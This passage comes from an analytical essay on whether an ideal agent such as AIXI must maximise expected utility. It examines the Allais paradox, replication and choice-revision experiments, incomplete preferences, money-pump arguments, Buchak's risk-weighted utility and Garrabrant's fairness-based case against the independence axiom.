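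Computer science has a famous case of this kind. In the 1930s Alonzo Church and Alan Turing defined computability in quite different ways, but their definitions cover the same functions. Nobody can prove that these are all the functions a person could calculate by following rules, since "following rules" is not a mathematical notion. Almost everyone accepts that they are, because the two definitions agree.

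The parallel is limited, though, because many different definitions of a computer give the same functions, whereas changing the axioms of preference usually gives a different decision rule. That rule may be just as narrow. The economists Itzhak Gilboa and David Schmeidler weakened independence, added an axiom about aversion to uncertainty, and derived the rule of choosing the option whose lowest expected utility over a set of probability distributions is highest. So the neatness of the result is little reason to prefer expected utility to its rivals. The reason has to be that its axioms are more natural, which means an objection to a single axiom does matter. The naturalness of the axioms was only ever evidence, not proof, but someone who comes to find independence unnatural has lost part of that evidence.

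### What the body of theory supports

Kosoy puts more weight on what other researchers have built with expected utility, such as control theory, game theory and reinforcement learning theory. She starts with plausible assumptions and tries to construct a theory from them. The theory is more likely to be on the right track if it turns out to be rich, fits well with other knowledge, explains things or is useful in practice. If the attempt fails, we have probably still learned something.

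This is a reasonable way to judge a working assumption, but the three fields give expected utility less support than the list suggests. Game theory and the axioms come from the same book. Von Neumann and Morgenstern needed numerical utilities to say how much a randomised strategy is worth to a player, so the two fit together partly because they were designed to.

Control theory supports the assumption less well. One standard kind of controller keeps a system such as an aircraft on course at the lowest expected cost, given a model of the aircraft and of random disturbances. The control theorist John Doyle showed in *Guaranteed Margins for LQG Regulators* (1978) that such a controller can have an arbitrarily small margin of safety, so that a tiny error in the model can make the system unstable. Engineers then developed robust control, in which the designer specifies a range of possible errors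 and looks for a controller that copes with all of them. A defender of expected utility can reply that the designer should have put probabilities on the errors and averaged over them. But the designer often has no such probabilities, and robust control does well by Kosoy's own standards of richness and practical use.

Some risk-sensitive reinforcement learning agents only rescale their rewards before averaging them, so they still maximise expected utility. Others use criteria that do not fit expected utility, such as conditional value at risk, a common criterion that averages only the worst outcomes, for example the worst half.

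An agent with this criterion has trouble planning one step at a time. Suppose it gets 20 if a coin lands tails. If the coin lands heads, it has to choose between a sure 5 and a second toss that gives it 12 or nothing. Before the first toss, the plan to gamble looks better, because the worst half of the possible outcomes are the ones after heads, and these average 6 with the gamble and 5 without it. Once the coin has landed heads, the worst half of the remaining outcomes averages 0 with the gamble and 5 without it, so the agent takes the sure 5. It drops the plan it thought best, even though that plan already allowed for heads.

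An agent that maximises expected reward cannot get into this position, because anything that improves the part of its plan that follows heads improves the whole plan. This is the independence axiom applied to the branches of a plan, and it greatly reduces the calculation needed. With two actions and two possible percepts at each of ten steps, an agent that plans backwards from the end has to compare two actions about 350,000 times. A complete plan gives an action for each of the 1,023 sequences of percepts that can come before a choice, and the number of such plans has 308 digits. An agent whose decision rule does not let it improve a plan one part at a time may have to compare whole plans, unless it finds a shortcut.

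Another possible explanation for the size of the theory is that expected utility makes the mathematics manageable. In that case, researchers would have built on it whether or not an ideal agent had to follow the rule. Other rules sometimes have the same advantage. For example, a robust planner can also work backwards if it assumes that an adversary picks the worst model afresh at each step.

The advantage does not fully extend to AIXI. Kosoy notes that when environments may contain traps, even approximating the policy with the highest expected utility is NP-hard, which computer scientists take to mean that no efficient method exists. This is true even when there are only a few candidate environments and none of them involves randomness. The results that make expected utility look practical mostly concern easier environments than those AIXI is supposed to handle.

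Still, tractability is a good reason to adopt expected utility as a working assumption, since researchers will not get far on Kosoy's other problems with a theory they cannot calculate with. But tractability does little to show that an agent that chooses differently has made a mistake. The theory's success may also be some evidence that it is true, but how much depends on what researchers would have achieved with a rival rule and the same decades of effort, which nobody knows.

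### The Allais paradox

Another common objection is that humans have no utility function, as behavioural economists have supposedly shown. The best-known example comes from the economist Maurice Allais. In the usual version, someone draws a ball at random from an urn with a hundred numbered balls, and the player makes two separate choices, between A and B and between C and D.

| | Ball 1 | Balls 2–11 | Balls 12–100 |
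|---|---|---|---|
| A | $1 million | $1 million | $1 million |
| B | nothing | $5 million | $1 million |
| C | $1 million | $1 million | nothing |
| D | nothing | $5 million | nothing |

Many people prefer A to B, because A makes them rich for certain and B carries a small risk of winning nothing. They also prefer D to C, because D's prize is five times as large and the chance of winning it is only slightly lower, 10 per cent rather than 11 per cent.

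The first two columns are the same for A as for C, and the same for B as for D. The pairs differ only in the last column, and within each pair that column makes no difference, since both options pay $1 million there in the first pair and nothing in the second. Independence therefore requires anyone who prefers A to B to prefer C to D. The conflict also shows up in the expected utilities. Let $u(0)$, $u(1)$ and $u(5)$ be the utilities of nothing, $1 million and $5 million. Preferring A to B means that

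$$u(1) > 0.01\,u(0) + 0.10\,u(5) + 0.89\,u(1)$$

and taking $0.89\,u(1)$ from both sides leaves

$$0.11\,u(1) > 0.01\,u(0) + 0.10\,u(5)$$

Preferring D to C means that

$$0.01\,u(0) + 0.10\,u(5) + 0.89\,u(0) > 0.11\,u(1) + 0.89\,u(0)$$

and taking $0.89\,u(0)$ from both sides gives the opposite inequality. No utility function fits both preferences, however cautious the person is about money.

When Savage first faced Allais's problem, his choices violated his own theory. He then persuaded himself that he had made an error. Dietrich, Staras and Sugden examine this change of mind as a piece of reasoning in *Savage's response to Allais as Broomean reasoning*.

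Kosoy would predict Savage's change of mind. She finds the objection from human behaviour deeply unconvincing, partly because she suspects that much of the research does not replicate. Even if it does, she thinks the interesting thing about irrational behaviour is that we recognise it as irrational. She says that people who learn about it behave differently, unless the matter is too minor to be worth the effort. She concludes that such behaviour is better explained by limits on computation or information, errors that would disappear in the long run, or random noise, and is not a fundamental fact about human preferences.

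### Whether the findings replicate

Her suspicion about replication does not hold for the central results. Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky's 1979 paper on prospect theory reported departures from expected utility. In the theory, people judge outcomes as gains or losses and weight them out of proportion to their probabilities. Ruggeri and colleagues' *Replicating patterns of prospect theory for decision under risk* (2020) repeated the original tests with 4,098 participants in 19 countries and 13 languages, changing only the currencies and amounts. The results replicated for 94 per cent of the items and twelve of the thirteen contrasts that the theory predicts, although some effects were weaker than in 1979.

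The objection rests on the departures from expected utility found in behavioural economics, and those departures are real, though the Allais pattern is less uniform than its fame suggests, since it depends on the payoffs and on how the experimenter presents them. Kosoy may be right about other parts of the field.

### Whether people correct their choices

Her second reason matters more, because a departure can be replicable and still be a mistake. In 1974 Paul Slovic and Tversky gave people a version of Allais's problem. Those who violated independence then read an argument for respecting it, and those who respected it read Allais's argument for violating it. When they all chose again, the violations persisted. However, the test had only 29 subjects and used imaginary money.

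Bayle, Dubois and Varaine (2026) point out in *Reconsidering mistakes* that Humphrey and Kruse replicated this finding in 2024, with 147 subjects and real payments. Before reading any arguments, 60 subjects violated independence, split about evenly between Allais's pattern and its opposite. Of these 60, 32 switched to respecting the axiom after reading the argument for it, as Kosoy would expect. But of the 87 who had respected the axiom, 33 switched to violating it after reading the argument against it. The total number of violations barely changed, from 60 to 61, and 50 of the 61 now followed Allais's pattern. If a change of mind after reflection shows that the first choice was a mistake, then many of the subjects who first respected the axiom had also made a mistake.

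The strongest evidence for Kosoy seems to come from *When Choices Are Mistakes* (2022), in which Nielsen and Rehbeck asked people about the axioms directly. Their 110 laboratory subjects first saw six rules, including transitivity and independence, as patterns of coloured circles that stood for unknown lotteries with prizes of up to $30. For each rule, they decided whether to let it make a choice for them or to choose for themselves. They then chose between specific lotteries, which Nielsen and Rehbeck had selected to provoke violations of the rules. Finally, they saw each conflict between a rule they had adopted and a choice they had made, and could change the choice, drop the rule, do both or do nothing. Any of these decisions could determine what they were paid.

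To check that people were not simply agreeing with whatever they saw, Nielsen and Rehbeck mixed in the opposite of each axiom. The opposite of transitivity, for example, says that anyone who prefers A to B and B to C should prefer C to A. On average, about 85 per cent of the subjects adopted a given axiom and about 10 per cent its opposite. For independence the figures were 83 and 14 per cent. Yet three quarters of those who adopted independence went on to violate it at least once. Nielsen and Rehbeck also ran a shorter version online, with 500 participants, that dealt only with independence and its opposite. When people faced a conflict, they responded as follows:

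| Rule in conflict with the choices | Changed choices to fit the rule | Dropped the rule | Left the conflict | Other |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All six axioms, laboratory | 47% | 13% | 37% | 3% |
| Independence, laboratory | 34% | 16% | 47% | 3% |
| Independence, online | 31% | 24% | 40% | 5% |
| Opposite of independence, online | 31% | 22% | 41% | 6% |

Over all six axioms, people who resolved a conflict usually did so in the axiom's favour. Nielsen and Rehbeck interpret this as evidence that violations are often mistakes, but they do not claim that violations are mistakes in general. The result is much weaker for independence, the axiom that matters most here. The most common response was to leave the conflict unresolved, and the online participants changed their choices to fit an absurd rule exactly as often as to fit independence.

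Bayle and colleagues reanalysed the data axiom by axiom, accounting for repeated observations from the same people. They found that when people revised their choices, they favoured only two axioms over their opposites, transitivity and the independence of irrelevant alternatives. The second is a different axiom from independence, despite its name, and requires that someone who picks an option from three still pick it when one of the others is removed. A new experiment with 451 participants confirmed the result for irrelevant alternatives. For the independence axiom itself, they found no such tendency in either the laboratory or the online data.

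They suggest that independence is harder to grasp because it involves mixtures of lotteries, so people may fail to see a violation even when someone points it out. Kosoy could then count the failure to correct a choice as one more limit on human computation. One detail of the online experiment fits this explanation badly. Nielsen and Rehbeck also gave the participants a test of cognitive reflection, which consists of questions with a tempting wrong answer. Participants who scored below average responded to conflicts with independence by changing their lottery choices 36 per cent of the time and by dropping the axiom 17 per cent of the time. For those who scored above average, the figures were 27 and 30 per cent. If violations came from a lack of thought, the more reflective participants should have been more willing to correct them. This analysis was exploratory, though, and a short test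 is a limited measure of anyone's reasoning.

Herweg, Hippel and colleagues (2026), in *Axiom Preferences and Choice Mistakes under Risk*, suspected that the absurd rules had made the axioms look better than they were. They removed these rules, let subjects revise all their choices whether or not the choices conflicted with a rule, and used lotteries for which a person might have a reason to break an axiom. In one problem, both lotteries pay €30 with a probability of 20 per cent, but the first pays €9 with a probability of 42 per cent and the second with a probability of only 38 per cent. Judged by these probabilities, the first is clearly better. But the same random number determines both payoffs, and in a fifth of all cases the first lottery pays nothing when the second would have paid €30. Someone who dreads the regret of missing the €30 may prefer the second lottery, as 42 per cent of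 90 subjects did in an earlier experiment with a similar problem.

Herweg and colleagues counted a violation as a mistake if the subject ended up endorsing the axiom and choosing in line with it, and as intentional if the subject kept violating the axiom and did not endorse it. Of the violations they could classify, nearly 70 per cent were intentional. Of the subjects they could classify, about half the total, 24 per cent never broke an axiom, 24 per cent did so only by mistake, and 52 per cent broke at least one intentionally. They tested transitivity, two other axioms, and branch independence, a relative of independence, but not independence in its general form. Because they picked lotteries that offered a motive for breaking the axioms, we can infer little from their figures about how often people do so in ordinary life.

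Some evidence also supports Kosoy's view. Herweg and colleagues cite several experiments in which people revisited their earlier choices, without a lecture on the axioms, and tended to move closer to expected utility. In another experiment, by Benjamin and colleagues, people first chose separately in two cases, one with a simple lottery and one with a compound lottery with the same odds. When they then saw the two lotteries side by side, they revised their choices, on average, in the direction that independence requires.

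Together, the experiments support Kosoy's claim for some axioms and some people, but not as a general claim about departures from expected utility. The evidence on independence is at best mixed, since many people who understand what the axiom requires and have the chance to comply choose not to.

It is harder to say what this implies for an ideal agent. Some people who read the argument against Allais's choices may keep those choices because they haven't understood it, while others may give them up in deference to the experimenter. To connect the two questions, Mongin (2019) proposes that experimenters collect people's considered judgements as well as their choices, use the judgements to pick out a group of rational subjects, and give weight to the decision rules that this group endorses. He takes the idea from experiments by followers of Allais in the 1970s. Those who think that facts about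 people can never support a norm will reject Mongin's proposal, but Kosoy can hardly do so, because her own reply appeals to what people accept when they reflect.

The human evidence also matters to Kosoy in practice, because she wants to design an AI that learns its user's values, and she proposes to do this by treating humans as agents in the sense of her theory. If some users reject independence on reflection, an AI that fits a utility function to their behaviour will treat a considered preference as noise. AIXI could still be an excellent model of an ideal agent if no human had a utility function.

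### Two tests for an objection

Kosoy does not think these arguments put expected utility beyond question. She says that a productive objection would either offer a demonstrably superior alternative or give a good argument that nobody can solve some extremely concrete problem without one. Until someone does this, she thinks the best strategy is to press forward. She mentions three useful departures from expected utility, including her own theory of infra-Bayesianism, but says that they came out of work on concrete problems and that each can be restated in terms of expected utility. Readers who commented on her post mostly discussed other parts of it, such as her proposed measure of how agent-like a program is.

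The tests are good advice for a researcher deciding what to work on, because an axiom is easy to doubt and doubting it is not enough to build a better agent. Her own departures from the usual rule also suggest that researchers who carry on with their work will notice when the rule hinders it.

Asking for a superior alternative to expected utility requires a standard of comparison, which is hard to choose fairly. If the standard is average performance under the agent's own prior, maximising expected utility is best by definition, as AIXI is on Legg and Hutter's measure. Kosoy's list of key problems offers a fairer standard, guaranteed good performance in a particular environment. She writes that without such guarantees it is unclear why an agent that does best on average should do especially well in our universe, or why agents that do well in our universe should be the best on average.

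This comes close to questioning the rule that Kosoy calls unproblematic, but her doubt concerns AIXI's average over environments, not its average over chance within one. Suppose that in one environment action A leads permanently to a good state and action B to a bad one, and that in another environment the reverse is true. No agent can guarantee that it will do well in both, whatever its decision rule, so Kosoy attributes this part of the problem to the usual definition of a guarantee and not to the agent. She also considers the case where the true environment is not among the agent's hypotheses, and allows that the fault there may lie in how AIXI is defined.

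Kosoy's tests are also of little use against a philosopher who defends Allais's choices but isn't trying to offer a better theory of learning. Such a philosopher claims that an agent could choose that way, understand exactly what it was doing, and make no mistake. This could be true even if every productive theory of agents used expected utility, and the only way to find out is to argue about the axioms one at a time, which Kosoy advises against.

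## The view that an ideal agent may break the axioms

Most critics of expected utility attack completeness or independence. An agent without complete preferences has no view about some pairs of options. If an agent violates independence, its ranking of two options may depend on what else could have happened. To show that either kind of agent makes no mistake, a critic has to explain how it avoids the sure losses in the money-pump arguments.

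### Gaps in an agent's preferences

Suppose someone cannot choose between a Fabergé egg and a long-lost wedding album. They may be indifferent, meaning that they think the two equally good. In *There are no coherence theorems*, the philosopher Elliott Thornley suggests testing this by adding a dollar to the egg. An indifferent person will then prefer the egg, because any improvement breaks a tie, so someone who still cannot choose has a preferential gap instead. The fact that people have to choose something does not support completeness, since a person with a gap can pick arbitrarily.

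Philosophers often use small improvements like the extra dollar to argue that someone's preferences are incomplete. In *Small amendment arguments*, van Hees, Jitendranath and Luttens (2025) worked out when these arguments succeed and concluded that they need not reveal any problem for rational choice.

John Wentworth, who works on AI alignment, describes a simple system with a gap in its preferences in *Why Subagents?* (2019). A committee of two owns a pizza and swaps it for another only if neither member objects. One member wants pepperoni, the other wants mushrooms, and neither cares about the other's topping. The committee will swap a plain cheese pizza for one with either topping, and a pizza with either topping for one with both. It will never swap a pepperoni pizza for a mushroom pizza, or the reverse.

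This committee cannot be money-pumped, because any series of swaps that left it worse off would include one that lowered some member's utility, and that member would veto it. Yet the committee need not have a utility function. Suppose both members like extra cheese. The committee prefers pepperoni with extra cheese to ordinary pepperoni, but it will not swap a mushroom pizza for either. If we treat each refusal as a tie, both pepperoni pizzas must have the same utility as the mushroom one, and therefore as each other, which contradicts the committee's preference for extra cheese.

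Wentworth argues that a committee of this kind can represent any preferences without cycles over a finite number of options. Each member, which he calls a subagent, has its own utility function, and more complicated preferences may need more subagents. His main real-world example is a financial market. Economists treat markets as very hard to exploit, but a market in general has no utility function, because its behaviour depends on how wealth is distributed among the traders. Two markets with the same prices can hold different portfolios if they reached those prices by different routes. The traders will never spontaneously redistribute their wealth, so the market has no preference between distributions. Wentworth's argument does not cover agents that are uncertain, as AIXI is about almost everything, and he calls uncertainty a wide-open problem.

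### Swapping the egg for the album

The committee is safe because it keeps what it has whenever it cannot compare two options. An agent that picks arbitrarily in such cases can lose money. Suppose it prefers the egg to the egg minus a dollar, but cannot compare the album with either. It starts with the egg and is offered the album in exchange. Since it does not prefer the egg, it may accept. It may then trade the album for the egg minus a dollar for the same reason, which leaves it with the original egg and one dollar less. This can happen even if it knew about both offers from the beginning.

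The philosopher Ruth Chang suggested this pump in 1997. Gustafsson (2022) discusses it in *Money-Pump Arguments*, which defends the axioms with arguments of this type. In the pump against circular preferences, an agent that considers each swap separately will want to make every swap. Here, the agent with a gap is only free to make the swaps, and could refuse either one without acting against its preferences.

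Thornley therefore gives the agent a policy of never choosing anything worse than an option it has already turned down. The agent has given up A, so it will not take A-minus and keeps the album. It loses nothing by doing so, because it did not prefer A-minus to the album.

Thornley shows that the policy never forces the agent to take something it likes less, if the agent knows which trades are coming, can predict its own later choices, and has transitive strict preferences. Suppose the agent turns down the egg to reach a later choice between X and Y. Since it looks ahead, it does this only if at least one of them is not worse than the egg. The policy would force the agent to act against its preferences only if the agent preferred one of them, say X, and the policy allowed only Y. But the policy forbids X only if X is worse than the egg. Y is worse than X, so Y would also be worse than the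 egg, and the agent would not have turned the egg down.

This also weakens the case for the other axioms. Thornley points out that Gustafsson's money pumps for transitivity, independence and continuity all assume completeness. Wald's complete class theorem assumes both completeness and transitivity. A commenter replied with a proof that an agent cannot have circular preferences if it puts a price on every swap and nobody can money-pump it. Thornley accepted the proof, and the commenter acknowledged that it too assumes completeness, because an agent that can price every swap already has complete preferences. They ended up disagreeing mainly about whether earlier writers had made a serious error.

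### Does the agent end up with complete preferences anyway?

Under Thornley's policy, an agent that has given up the egg will refuse to swap the album for A-minus, while an agent that has always owned the album may agree. The first agent may simply have acquired a preference for the album. If every choice fills a gap in an agent's preferences in this way, an agent that makes enough choices may eventually behave as if its preferences were complete.

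Petersen (2023), in *Invulnerable Incomplete Preferences*, answers this worry, which he calls trammelling. He starts from a rule for single choices in Bradley's *A Note on Incompleteness, Transitivity and Suzumura Consistency* (2015). The agent discards every option it likes less than another, then every option it finds exactly as good as a discarded one, and picks freely from the rest. Bradley argues that rationality does not require complete preferences, or even transitive ones, as long as no cycle of preferences contains a strict preference.

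Petersen extends the rule to plans. Among the plans that are acceptable now, the agent does not choose any that had a better alternative at an earlier point. He proves that such an agent never accepts a sure loss or gives up a sure gain, even when chance affects the outcome. The proof covers agents that make a new plan at every step and agents that work backwards from their last choice. For the first kind, it requires that the probability of an event not depend on what the agent plans to do after it.

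In discussing trammelling, Petersen imagines a hungry and thirsty mule that cannot compare a bale of hay with a bucket of water, each five metres away. Once the mule sets off towards the hay, we can predict that it will arrive there. But it does not follow that the mule prefers hay, since it could just as well have set off towards the water. We cannot infer from an agent's choices which others it could have made without a mistake. Petersen also considers agents that meet options they had never thought of, and proves that some of these agents' preference gaps remain however many choices they face.

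A critic of *Invulnerable Incomplete Preferences* objected that the rule merely moves all the trammelling to the first moment, when the agent picks its plan. The objection has some merit, because a single run of the agent may look exactly like the behaviour of an agent with complete preferences. The difference shows across many runs. The mule may choose the hay today and the water tomorrow, and its choices may still vary when it is offered a little more hay. If it were indifferent between hay and water, the extra hay would make it choose the hay every time.

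### Why an agent might want to fill the gaps

Wentworth later changed his mind about committees. He and David Lorell argue in *Why Not Subagents?* (2023) that a system with incomplete preferences can usually do better, by its own standards, if it makes them complete. In their example, two people called David and John share a pizza, and each can veto a swap. Their utilities for three of the toppings are:

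| | Mushroom | Anchovy | Pepperoni |
|---|---|---|---|
| David | 1 | 3 | 2 |
| John | 2 | 1 | 3 |

Both prefer pepperoni to mushroom. But John vetoes any swap from mushroom to anchovy, and David vetoes any swap from anchovy to pepperoni.

Suppose that, over 100 evenings, they have a mushroom pizza and are offered anchovy on 40, and have an anchovy pizza and are offered pepperoni on the other 60. With both vetoes in force, they eat 40 mushroom pizzas and 60 anchovy ones, which gives David a total of 220 and John 140. They could instead sign a contract in advance under which John gives up his veto and a random draw gives David a two-thirds chance of having to give up his. On average, they would then still eat 60 anchovy pizzas, but the other 40 would be pepperoni instead of mushroom. David's expected total would rise to 260 and John's to 180.

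Wentworth and Lorell claim that such a contract is available whenever a system prefers one option to another and cannot compare either with a third. Only a system without such gaps has no reason to change, and they show that it has a utility function. If they are right, markets should also tend towards having a utility function, because anyone who finds a market without one could arrange the missing contract and charge for it. They ask economists who say that most markets lack a utility function why those economists have not become rich this way.

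They present the argument as a sketch and list several weaknesses. For example, David and John must agree about which offers are likely, and they look ahead when they sign the contract but not when they consider a swap. The contract is also risky for John, because if David keeps his veto, they eat anchovy every evening and John's total falls to 100. John accepts this risk because he maximises expected utility, so the argument assumes that each subagent already follows the rule that the whole system is supposed to adopt.

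Much of the gain from the contract also comes from the vetoes, but an agent with gaps in its preferences need not refuse every swap between options it cannot compare. An agent like Petersen's could consider whole policies from the start and choose one that both David and John prefer to refusing every swap. It would then have nothing to gain from the contract.

Still, Wentworth and Lorell are right that if an agent can randomise between policies, every policy that cannot be improved for one subagent without hurting another is the best policy under some weighting of the subagents' utilities. In the example, an agent that gave David's tastes twice the weight of John's would score anchovy and pepperoni at 7 each and mushroom at 4, so it could behave exactly as the contract specifies. An agent with gaps can therefore avoid every sure loss without settling on one set of weights, but its policy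 will be one that some maximiser of expected utility could have chosen.

An agent that cannot rank two sure outcomes may still be able to rank gambles over them. Suppose a coin toss has decided which of two boxes contains the egg and which the album, the agent doesn't know how the coin landed, and someone adds a dollar to the left box. However the coin landed, the agent has no preference between the boxes' contents, because a dollar does not settle the choice between egg and album. Yet the left box offers the same chances of an egg or an album as the right box, plus a dollar. *Stochastic Dominance for Incomplete Preferences* defends the view that rationality requires the agent to prefer the left box. A committee of expected utility maximisers would agree, because every member who wants the dollar would vote for that box. AIXI rarely knows what an action will lead to, so gaps in preferences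 might be less of an obstacle for an agent in its position than the choice between egg and album suggests.

### An agent that cares about risk

The standard objection to independence, according to *The Sequential Dominance Argument for the Independence Condition of Expected Utility Theory*, is that it conflicts with preferences that seem rational, such as Allais's. In *Risk and Rationality* (2013), the philosopher Lara Buchak gives the most developed theory of how such preferences could be rational. She holds that besides beliefs and desires, a rational agent may have its own attitude to risk, which determines how much it values a chance of doing better.

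To calculate Buchak's risk-weighted expected utility, list the possible utilities of a gamble from worst to best, $u_1 \le u_2 \le \dots \le u_n$, and let $P_i$ be the probability of getting at least $u_i$. The gamble is worth

$$u_1 + \sum_{i=2}^{n} r(P_i)\,(u_i - u_{i-1})$$

The agent is sure to get at least the worst outcome, so the utility of that outcome counts in full. Each possible improvement is then weighted by $r(p)$, where $p$ is the probability of getting at least that much and $r$ is the risk function. The function $r$ never decreases as $p$ rises, with $r(0) = 0$ and $r(1) = 1$. If $r(p) = p$, the formula gives ordinary expected utility. If $r(p) = p^2$, the agent is cautious, and a 50 per cent chance of an improvement counts for only a quarter of its value.

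In the earlier choice, a safe action pays 0.6 and a risky one pays 1 with a probability of 0.7 and otherwise nothing. With $r(p) = p^2$, the risky action is worth 0 + 0.7² × 1 = 0.49. The safe action is still worth 0.6, so the agent takes it. AIXI would take the risky action if its chance of success were above 60 per cent, whereas this agent would take it only above about 77 per cent.

An agent that maximises expected utility could also make this one choice if it valued the safe payoff more highly. But with the same risk function, an agent that values $5 million twice as much as $1 million will make both of Allais's choices, and no agent that maximises expected utility can make both. As Petersen notes, ordinary risk aversion is compatible with judging each possible outcome separately, while Buchak's theory allows agents not to do so.

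*On The Independence Axiom*, an essay on LessWrong, traces this type of formula to the economist John Quiggin, who proposed it in 1982. Psychologists and economists have mostly used it to describe how people choose. Buchak claims that people who choose this way may be perfectly rational.

### Abandoning a plan

Suppose that before the agent chooses, someone tosses a fair coin. On tails, it gets a payoff of 1 and makes no choice. On heads, it faces the same choice between the safe and the risky action. It can compare two plans before the toss:

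| Plan for heads | On tails | On heads | Risk-weighted value | Expected utility |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safe action | 1 | 0.6 | 0.7 | 0.8 |
| Risky action | 1 | 1 with probability 0.7, otherwise 0 | 0.7225 | 0.85 |

The safe plan guarantees 0.6 and has a 50 per cent chance of another 0.4, so it is worth 0.6 + 0.5² × 0.4 = 0.7. The risky plan has an 85 per cent chance of paying 1, because it pays on tails and on 70 per cent of heads, so it is worth 0.85² = 0.7225. The agent therefore plans to take the risk. But if the coin lands heads, the risky action is worth 0.7² = 0.49 and the safe action is worth 0.6, so the agent takes the safe action.

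Like the earlier agent that averaged only its worst outcomes, it drops a plan that already allowed for heads. Before the toss, it accepted the risk only because the coin might land tails, which violates independence. After heads, that possibility is gone, so it no longer accepts the risk. An agent that maximises expected utility prefers the risky action both before and after the toss.

An agent can handle this conflict in three well-known ways. A *naive* agent picks whichever plan looks best at each moment, without considering whether it will follow that plan later. Suppose it starts with the safe plan, and a dealer charges 0.01 for each change. Before the toss, the agent pays to change to the risky plan, since 0.7125 is more than 0.7. If the coin lands heads, it pays again to change back. It gets 0.58 instead of 0.6 on heads, and 0.99 instead of 1 on tails, so either way it would have done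 better to ignore the dealer.

A *sophisticated* agent predicts that it will take the safe action on heads, so it treats the risky plan as one it cannot carry out. It settles for the safe plan and does not pay the dealer for a change it would reverse. This does not protect it from every money pump. Suppose the dealer sells a device that will force the agent to take the risky action on heads. The agent buys it at a price of 0.01, because the risky plan is then worth 0.7125. But it could have had the same plan for free by taking the risky action when the time came. *On The Independence Axiom* at first said that sophisticated agents are immune to money pumps, but now includes a correction made after Thornley raised the general point.

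A *resolute* agent picks the plan that looks best at the start and keeps to it. It takes the risky action on heads, although it would prefer the safe one if there were no coin. The dealer makes no money from this agent by either method. The philosopher Edward McClennen defended this way of choosing in *Rationality and Dynamic Choice* (1990).

Someone who rejects independence can use the resolute agent to answer a well-known argument by the economist Peter Hammond. In 1988 Hammond proved that an agent must satisfy independence if it always follows its plans and if its choice at each point depends only on what can still happen. *On The Independence Axiom* points out that only the first condition is needed to stop the pump. A resolute agent follows its plans but lets its choice depend on what would have happened if the coin had landed tails.

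Many philosophers find this hard to accept, and Gustafsson argues against it in a chapter of his book. A second agent with the same risk function might face the safe and risky actions without any coin toss. After heads, the resolute agent has the same prospects and beliefs as this second agent, yet it chooses differently. People keep promises that have become burdensome, but usually because somebody relies on them, and nobody relies on this plan. A defender can reply that the agent cares about the risk in its plan as a whole, including what would have happened after tails. The disagreement is then about whether risks that did not materialise can be a reason to act. The pump does not settle this, because the resolute agent loses nothing to the dealer.

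### Which of these agents could AIXI be?

We can describe AIXI as choosing a whole policy before its first percept, or as deciding again at every step with updated weights. The two descriptions agree because, as Leike points out, AIXI's original plan remains the best one.

If we replace AIXI's expected utility with Buchak's formula, choosing one policy at the start is no longer equivalent to recalculating at every step. An agent that chooses a policy at the start and follows it is resolute. An agent that recalculates is naive, or sophisticated if it takes its own later choices into account. Only the resolute agent is sure to follow the policy it ranks highest at the start, so a risk-weighted AIXI must be resolute to be ideal by that standard.

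Resolute choice is easier to explain for such an agent than for a person. The agent makes only one decision and then carries it out, so it needs no willpower to resist a later preference. It also has a definite starting point, the moment before its first percept. A person has to decide which plan counts as the original one, and the plan they made last year may differ from the one they made this morning.

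The drawback is that a resolute agent with Buchak's risk function, unlike AIXI, cannot discard an environment once the evidence has ruled it out. If tails had paid 0 instead of 1, the safe plan would have been worth 0.5² × 0.6 = 0.15 and the risky plan 0.35² = 0.1225, so the agent would have planned to take the safe action. What the agent should do after heads therefore depends on a payoff that it knows it will not receive. After a million steps, its choice may still depend on what its policy would have earned in environments that it ruled out on the second step. An agent with unlimited computing power can do this, but the theory loses AIXI's convenient separation between updating on the past and planning for the future.

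Incomplete preferences require less of an agent. Thornley's agent has to remember the options it has turned down, but it never has to choose an option it likes less than another available one.

### Garrabrant's case against independence

The mathematician Scott Garrabrant thinks that an agent should keep caring about possibilities that its observations have ruled out. In a 2022 comment that *On The Independence Axiom* quotes, he called expected utility maximisation a mistake. As far as he knows, every argument for utility assumes that when you make an observation, you stop caring about the worlds where you would have observed something else. He draws on research into *updateless* agents, which choose a policy from the standpoint they had before their observations and keep to it.

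An updateless agent can still satisfy independence by choosing the policy with the highest expected utility under its prior, as AIXI does. Updatelessness removes an argument for independence, because an updateless agent could violate the axiom and still keep to its plans. A critic of the axiom still needs a reason for an agent to violate it, and Garrabrant's reason is fairness.

In his example, Alice wants to live in Atlanta and her husband Bob wants to live in Boston. Bob's preference is stronger, so they would choose Boston. Then Bob learns that he has an 80 per cent chance of a job in California. He would like California much more than either city, and Alice would like it about as much as Boston. They agree to go to California if he gets the job. If he does not, they will go to Atlanta, because the plan already gives Bob a large chance of what he wants most. The possibility of California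 has reversed their preference between Boston and Atlanta, which the independence axiom forbids.

Garrabrant's rule for such choices is to work out the expected utility for each of the conflicting interests and take the *geometric* average of the results. For two people who count equally, this ranks options in the same order as multiplying their expected utilities, a method that also appears in the theory of bargaining. Suppose the utilities are:

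| | Atlanta | Boston | California |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alice | 0.6 | 0.4 | 0.4 |
| Bob | 0.2 | 0.5 | 1 |

Without California, the couple choose Boston, because its product of utilities is 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.20 and Atlanta's is 0.6 × 0.2 = 0.12. With an 80 per cent chance of California, falling back on Atlanta gives Alice 0.44 and Bob 0.84, for a product of about 0.370. Falling back on Boston gives them 0.4 and 0.9, for a product of 0.360, so they choose Atlanta as the fallback. If they added their utilities instead of multiplying them, they would choose Boston in both cases.

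Garrabrant considers the obvious money pump, in which someone offers to let the couple move to Boston for a penny after Bob has failed to get the job. They refuse because they still count the chance Bob had of getting it. This is resolute choice again, motivated by a sense of fairness that many people will recognise. Alice accepted the plan because it gave her something if Bob didn't get the job, and it would be unfair to take that away once he didn't. Garrabrant thinks a single person can treat their own conflicting desires in the same way.

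Critics replied that the couple could do better with insurance, by agreeing that if the job fell through, they would go to Boston and Bob would compensate Alice. Garrabrant answers that he chose a decision too big for adequate compensation. Others said that the couple only seems to violate independence, because moving to Boston after a promise of Atlanta is a different outcome from moving to Boston without that promise. Under either description, Alice and Bob do not seem to have made a mistake. The example is less convincing for an agent like AIXI, which has a single reward signal and no separate parties to treat fairly.

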